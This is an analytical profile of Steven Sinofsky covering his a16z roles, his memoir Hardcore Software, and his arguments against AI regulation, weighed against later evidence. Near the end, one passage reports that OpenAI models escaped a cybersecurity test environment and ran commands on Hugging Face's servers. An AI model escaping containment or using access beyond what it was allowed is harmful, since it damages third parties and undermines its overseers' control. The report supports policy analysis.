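Andreessen Horowitz has invested in all four companies that people most often associate with Sinofsky, but his role has varied. He took board seats at Tanium, whose software lets large organisations check and repair all their computers from one place, and at Everlaw, which helps lawyers search the documents in a case. He advised Box, an online file storage company, but had no vote on its board. In 2014 the firm led an investment in Product Hunt, a website where people post and vote on new products, which another company bought two years later. These were the firm's investments, and a board seat or advisory post is not evidence that he bought shares himself, although some biographies call all four his investments.

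a16z introduced him as a board partner in an April podcast, *What Running Windows at Microsoft Taught Steven Sinofsky About Apple* (2026), and its profile page, *Steven Sinofsky*, still listed him under that title in June. The page names no board seats. Much of the recent public work it lists is about business software and AI, including two items with Aaron Levie, the chief executive of Box.

### Writing *Hardcore Software*

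Sinofsky began publishing his memoir early in 2021, more than eight years after he left Microsoft. He had already written it but released it in instalments on Substack, a service for paid newsletters. The title comes from the recruiting advertisement that led him to apply to Microsoft. The memoir runs chronologically from his arrival in 1989 to Windows 8, and he meant it to be part business memoir and part management book about how large teams make decisions. A subscription cost $10 a month. Sinofsky wrote that the proceeds would pay the writers and editors who had worked on it, and that Substack had given him no advance.

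Sinofsky avoided a traditional publisher for *Hardcore Software* partly because of its length and partly so that he could add pictures and documents and revise the text as readers responded. He told The Hustle's *Steven Sinofsky is writing his Microsoft story on Substack* that after the first chapter, former colleagues were trading stories with him, including some he had forgotten. He also named two books he admired, a history of IBM's early mainframe computers and Alfred P. Sloan's *My Years with General Motors*. Both explain how a large company works from the inside, which is also the aim of *Hardcore Software*.

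Sinofsky published the epilogue on 4 December 2022 and counted about 115 sections, including bonus posts. He later self-published the work as a 920-page book, in hardcover and as an e-book.

To research his memoir, Sinofsky read old magazine cover stories and reviews of Microsoft's products, watched training videos on a VCR, and installed old software on the PCs and Macs he had in storage, according to ZDNet. The memoir is strongest where he prints or quotes documents from the time, such as the Cornell memo, because readers can check his story against them. It is also good on matters that only an insider could know, such as what worried the Office team about corporate contracts. But his recollections can overstate what his evidence shows. For example, he recalls Office's unearned revenue soaring in a year when the figures he quotes barely moved.

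Sinofsky's judgements of his own decisions need more caution. He told The Hustle that while writing he realised that many things he once fought for "did not matter". This shows that the book reflects his view from 2021 or later, when he knew how the iPhone, the iPad and Windows 8 had turned out. Some of its claims are also impossible to check. For example, in Hardcore Software's *108. The End of the PC Revolution [Epilogue]*, he writes that people who had encouraged the harsh commentary about him in 2012 have since apologised directly to him, but he does not name them.

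Thurrott is a useful judge of the book because he and Sinofsky often clashed during the Windows 8 years. He read it in reverse order, starting with Windows 8, to find out what had gone wrong. He recommends it highly and has since reread several parts. Sinofsky saw or shaped many of the events he describes. Thurrott, who wrote his own history of Windows from the outside, learned the reasons for decisions whose effects he had reported.

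Thurrott finds the book too long, full of grammatical mistakes and in need of a professional editor, even though Sinofsky had paid for editorial help. He also finds it self-aggrandising. Sinofsky regards Office 2007 as "peak Office" and Windows 7 as "peak Windows", and he led the development of both. On Windows 8, Thurrott thinks the decision to reimagine the product was right, and he finds Sinofsky's case that many forces inside and outside Microsoft made defeat unavoidable compelling. Yet he also blames Sinofsky for forcing a touch-first design on everyone, and complains that Sinofsky will call it too early but never wrong. This blame is hard to reconcile with the view that defeat was unavoidable, since a less radical design might at least have kept existing customers happy.

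The memoir is least helpful on Sinofsky's exit. Thurrott respects the near absence of personal material in the book, but he calls its explanation of the departure "purposefully incomplete" and did not get the closure he wanted. Sinofsky repeats that "it was time" and writes, "I was spent. The company was spent too." In the epilogue, he adds that no head of Windows had lasted through three major releases from start to finish, which makes his departure seem part of a pattern. He also says he stayed silent in 2012 because he thought the anger at him came from immediate frustration and would pass. The ban on disparaging Microsoft had expired at the end of 2013, so it does not explain why he was still so guarded when he wrote the book. He may have been observing his continuing duty of confidentiality or protecting former colleagues.

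## How Sinofsky came to argue against AI regulation

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, four days before Sinofsky published the epilogue of his memoir in his newsletter. Within a year he was writing about AI policy there too. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. The order required companies training the largest AI models to report that work and their safety tests to the government, and it directed dozens of federal agencies to write guidance and studies. Sinofsky responded the same week with *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*, which contains most of the arguments he has used since.

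### The case against the 2023 executive order

Some of his objections were about procedure. An executive order can only use powers that agencies already hold, so in Sinofsky's view its drafters ask what they can regulate rather than what they should. He also objected that an order leaves no record of public debate and that the next president can reverse it. Donald Trump did revoke this order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

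Sinofsky then asked readers to imagine regulators in the 1970s who feared that "electronic calculators" would outdo the best human mathematicians and therefore capped the speed of microprocessors. Other regulators might have limited how many computers could join the internet, or let only IBM build large databases under rules that IBM had helped to write. He wrote that people did have such fears, but that AI exists today because the government at the time was optimistic and let engineers carry on.

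The United States restricted exports of fast computers according to their measured performance, and had to raise the limits repeatedly in the 1990s as ordinary machines caught up. This supports Sinofsky's point that such limits quickly go out of date. But the limits covered only exports, and the American computer industry grew enormously while they were in force, so a numerical limit does not necessarily prevent a technology from growing.

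Sinofsky compared the AI of 2023 to the PC of 1990, which had "no networking, no USB, 2MB RAM". He drew on Trustworthy Computing, the security campaign Microsoft began in 2002, when he was running Office. By then the PC was 20 years old and engineers were dealing with "known behaviors and problems". A rule in 1990 that all software must receive security updates would have failed, because few PCs were connected and patching was unreliable. Sinofsky thinks a rule that AI must always give trustworthy answers would fail for the same reason. Nobody knew how to stop models from making things up, and he thought more innovation was the way to find out.

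This argument is persuasive against rules that require the impossible, but the order mostly required tests and reports. Microsoft also began Trustworthy Computing only after worms such as Code Red and Nimda had spread through its software and done damage in 2001. Learning from failure works well if everyone can recover from the first failure, and Sinofsky's critics doubt that this will be true of AI.

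He also argued that existing law already covers every use of AI. A doctor who makes a bad diagnosis cannot blame the computer, and discrimination is illegal whether or not software is involved. This argument works where a court can identify a responsible professional, but less well for the dangers the order singled out, such as help with biological weapons or models that evade human control. Sinofsky called these concerns legitimate but said that even poor models, and the internet before them, could already do all these things. But if the models of 2023 could already evade human control, that would have been a reason to want the order.

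The reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Sinofsky likened this compute threshold to a law fixing spreadsheets at 255 rows because the largest ones of the day had 255, and argued that engineers would find a way around it. But he gave too little weight to how the threshold worked. Crossing it triggered a report and did not stop anyone from training a model. Under the order, the figures were also provisional, and the Commerce Department had to keep updating them.

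He suspected regulatory capture. He had "no idea" where the numbers came from, but guessed that companies testifying to Congress had suggested limits that would not interfere with their own plans. He also counted 29 senior officials with some role in carrying out the order, and argued that only the largest companies could afford to deal with them all. His point about cost is fair, since extra paperwork is a greater burden for a small company. No evidence supports his guess about the numbers, and the threshold was so high that the rich companies he suspected would have been the first to reach it.

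Microsoft, his former employer, has since asked for much more regulation. In October 2026 its president, Brad Smith, called for global rules including an emergency brake and incident reports, according to *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk* (Revell, 2026). Sinofsky's theory predicts that an established company will want rules, but a sincerely worried company will want them too, so Smith's request does not show whether Microsoft is sincerely worried.

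Near the end of the essay, Sinofsky admitted that he was "by no means certain" AI would be the next great technology platform. He thought it might instead be a step along the way or an ingredient in existing products. This uncertainty fits his advice to wait, but fits less well with his warning that the order would hand "the next platform" to incumbents.

### SB 1047

SB 1047, the California bill that became the main fight over AI law in 2024, does not appear in any of that year's titles in *Hardcore Software by Steven Sinofsky*. The bill used the same figure of 10^26 operations, but applied only to models that had also cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

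Sinofsky's 2023 argument against fixed thresholds applies almost unchanged to this bill. His argument about regulatory capture is weaker here, because the $100 million condition would have spared nearly every startup, at least at first. His complaint about procedure does not apply, because he had written that people who feared AI should take their case through the legislative process, and the bill's supporters did so. Newsom also objected to the threshold, but he did so because he thought smaller models might be just as dangerous, so a law aimed only at the largest could give the public a false sense of security.

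Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was among the bill's best-known supporters. He argued that society cannot wait for a catastrophe before writing rules to prevent one, and that this bill asked for very little. It required no licence and would have let companies judge their own risks. Bengio's argument is the best answer to the comparison with Trustworthy Computing, because Sinofsky's method depends on learning from real failures, and Bengio was worried about failures too large to learn from in that way. He could not show in 2024 that such a failure was likely, but a bill this light needed less proof to justify it than a stricter one would have.

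### A tool, not a person

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model anyone could download that came close to OpenAI's best at reasoning. Sinofsky called such a rival inevitable. He argued that the big American companies had kept buying more hardware, while computing had usually advanced when cheap parts reached many people. If he was right, rules for the largest training runs were misdirected.

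That spring Sinofsky turned to the question of what AI is, calling it "just the next tools abstraction" in the title of an essay of 30 May 2025. On 8 June he praised *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which Apple researchers found that reasoning models failed completely once puzzles became hard enough. He summed up by saying that "AI is not human" and that treating it as human had been bad for the field. He mentioned Clippy, the Office paperclip, as a forerunner.

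If AI is a tool, whoever uses it is responsible for the result, and existing law already covers that person's conduct. Agents complicate this because they carry out long series of actions without anyone approving each one. A court can still hold the owner liable, but the harm may happen while nobody is watching.

In *Death of Software. Nah*, Sinofsky (2026) applied the same history to investors' fear that AI would wipe out software companies. He looked back at the arrival of the PC, online retail and streaming, and concluded that AI would change what people build and who builds it, but not how much they need to build. Duke, in *The death of software, the A24 of software*, agreed that there would be more software, but thought the comparison with media complicated Sinofsky's optimism, because an industry can produce more than ever while many of its companies lose money.

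### The summer of 2026

Sinofsky returned to regulation on 11 July 2026 with *Banning AI in Law School*. The University of Chicago Law School had barred phones and laptops from first-year classes as part of its policy on AI. He recalled that in 1982 two Harvard law students brought Osborne computers to an exam, and the school eventually banned computers from exams. A year later, as a new student at Cornell, he needed a dean's permission to write essays on his own Osborne, because the university was running an experiment with two $10,000 word processors. The organisers expected students to draft by hand and then book a machine to type up the result, but the students wanted to write at the machine, so there were never enough machines.

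It is one of his better stories, because it shows how people in charge of a new tool can misjudge what it is for. Sinofsky drew a very broad lesson from it: "Preemptive regulation is the enemy of progress." But Chicago's law school was deciding how to teach its own students, which is different from a government restricting a technology, and it was also encouraging students to use AI in clinical work. LLRX's *Fine. Let's Talk About the Laptop Ban* defends the policy mainly on the grounds that one student's screen distracts the people sitting nearby, which was not a problem with computers in 1983.

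He was also too quick to dismiss invented citations in court documents. He compared just over 1,000 known cases with about 65 million new lawsuits a year. But most lawsuits never involve a long legal brief, and the 1,000 cases include only inventions that a judge noticed. A useful rate would compare those cases with the number of briefs that lawyers wrote with AI. Sinofsky conceded that he "can't prove" AI will turn out as well as the PC or the internet, and he repeated that AI is "already a governed and regulated technology", subject to the law on liability, copyright, civil rights and antitrust.

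His next essay, on 23 July, was about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reports that the day before, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had said that the Chinese company Moonshot built its K3 model by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. Sinofsky said that attempts to bring in the government were short-sighted and that the arguments for them were technically weak.

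Sinofsky had some support. LawAI, a legal research group, argues that distillation is not theft, because the distiller never obtains the original model's weights or code and copyright does not fit. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* objects to the phrase "distillation attacks" because researchers and businesses use the technique routinely, but it also supports stopping Chinese labs from hacking their way to more information than a model's maker intends to release. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argues for government action whether or not distillation is theft, because large-scale copying could weaken the incentive to invest in new models and help China get around export controls. The programmer Simon Willison reported that Anthropic also wanted a crackdown. A narrow rule against fraudulent bulk access would leave ordinary distillation alone, so Sinofsky's objection is strongest against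 broader measures.

On 27 July a16z posted a podcast with Sinofsky titled "AI Doesn't Need New Rules Yet". He criticised the precautionary principle, the idea that a new technology should be shown to be safe before people may use it, and argued that open-source software has historically sped up innovation. The "yet" in the title leaves room for new rules later. Sinofsky has never claimed that AI will need none, but he has not said what evidence would persuade him that they were needed.

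His essay of 29 September, *Government(s) Controlling AI Sounds Safer, But…*, used encryption as an example of the US government controlling a technology and abusing that control. He had made a related point in 2023, recalling that officials once treated encryption software as a munition while opponents printed the code on T-shirts. By 2026, the White House had asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, although it had no specific authority to block a release, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. This is the improvised government power that Sinofsky had warned about. Transformer also criticised the improvisation, but argued that companies should not decide alone how to release such models. A clear statute would address both concerns, but Sinofsky thinks new rules of that kind are premature.

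### Three claims and the later evidence

Sinofsky's prediction about thresholds has held up well. Developers now train models more efficiently, so the same amount of computing produces a more capable model. Unless the threshold is revised, some of the models it was meant to cover could therefore fall below it. In 2023 Sinofsky feared that the threshold would constrain innovators, but it may be more likely to leave powerful models unreported.

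That is as much a case for a better trigger as for having no rule. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers as companies, regardless of which models they make. Such a rule would not go out of date when training became more efficient, and it would not apply to small companies.

Sinofsky's claim about the pace of AI has held up badly. He wrote in 2023 that however fast AI was advancing, it was not matching the exponential growth of microprocessors, whose transistor counts doubled about every two years. In March 2025 the independent evaluator METR, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, found that the length of task AI can complete had been doubling about every seven months. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to complete it, and counts a model as able to complete tasks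 of a given length if it succeeds half the time. At that rate, the length grows roughly tenfold every two years, while transistor counts only doubled.

The two measures are not the same, because transistors are parts, and a model that can do a task ten times longer is not necessarily ten times more useful. Sinofsky also wrote in 2023 that nobody had a reliable measure of AI capabilities. If so, he had no basis for saying that AI was the slower of the two, and the measures that exist now suggest it is the faster.

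His third claim was that "we simply have no in-market products, and that means no in-market problems". This was an exaggeration even then, since elsewhere in the essay he wrote that AI was exciting because so many people could use it at once. An incident in July 2026 challenged the claim more seriously. During a cybersecurity evaluation, as Truth on the Market describes, OpenAI's models combined several unknown software flaws, escaped their test environment and ran commands on the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

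This happened in the company's own tests, not in a product on the market, so it does not strictly contradict Sinofsky's wording. But it is evidence against his advice, because a government that waited for customers to report faults would have had no warning of this one. Days earlier, he had written that "no one is confused about accountability", because an agent always runs on behalf of someone. OpenAI was plainly accountable here, but that did not prevent the break-in.

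Sinofsky's security essay of 30 August, *Armageddon by Anthropomorphism*, argues that AI changes the speed and scale of computer security but not its basic nature. Rob Lefferts, a security executive at Microsoft, similarly said in CRN's *Microsoft's Rob Lefferts On Rise Of AI Attacks* that attacks come faster but are not new in kind, and that defenders still need the same monitoring. The Hugging Face agents exploited ordinary software flaws, and better defences could have stopped them.

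But a large enough change in scale can defeat defences that depended on the old one. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft looks beyond faster patching to safer software in the AI era* (2026) reports that David Weston, who leads AI security at Microsoft, argued in August that security had long relied on serious flaws being rare and that AI was ending this. *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), makes a similar point about systems built for the speed of human thought. In October, newly found flaws in the programming language PHP led to a surge in hacking. In *On technological fatalism and the imminent cybersecurity disaster*, Häggström (2026) blames the surge on the abilities of current AI models and calls it probably the worst few days in the history of cybersecurity. Häggström has long warned about AI risk and was writing while the attacks were still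 under way, so his ranking may not last, but the attacks harmed the public at large and were not a laboratory accident.

The essay's title is aimed at people who describe AI as if it were a person with intentions. The criticism may be fair to some of them, but it does not address the concern about Hugging Face. Nobody at OpenAI chose to attack the site, and its servers were just as exposed whether or not the software that broke in had anything like a motive.

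### The conflict of interest

Sinofsky is a board partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies and opposed SB 1047. Lighter regulation would probably make many of those investments worth more. The firm also publishes some of his work. The day before his July podcast, it posted co-founder Ben Horowitz's defense of open-source AI against new restrictions (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026). John O'Farrell, a former general partner at the firm, wrote in the *New York Times* that the industry and his former partners made "a huge mistake" in spending hundreds of millions of dollars to fight regulation.

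a16z attaches a notice to its podcasts and posts stating that the views are those of the individual and not the firm. This is standard legal language and reveals little about how independent anyone is. A better defence is that his arguments stand or fall on their merits. Gains in training efficiency support him on thresholds and METR's measurements count against him on pace, whoever pays him. He also brings a long personal history with regulation from Microsoft, so he may well have held these views without the firm's encouragement.

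His interests matter more where readers have to take his word for something, as with his guess about who chose the 10^26 figure. They also matter because his charge of regulatory capture rests on motive. Sinofsky asks readers to distrust rules that large AI companies helped to write, because those companies stand to gain. Readers who accept that reasoning should also apply it to a venture capital firm.
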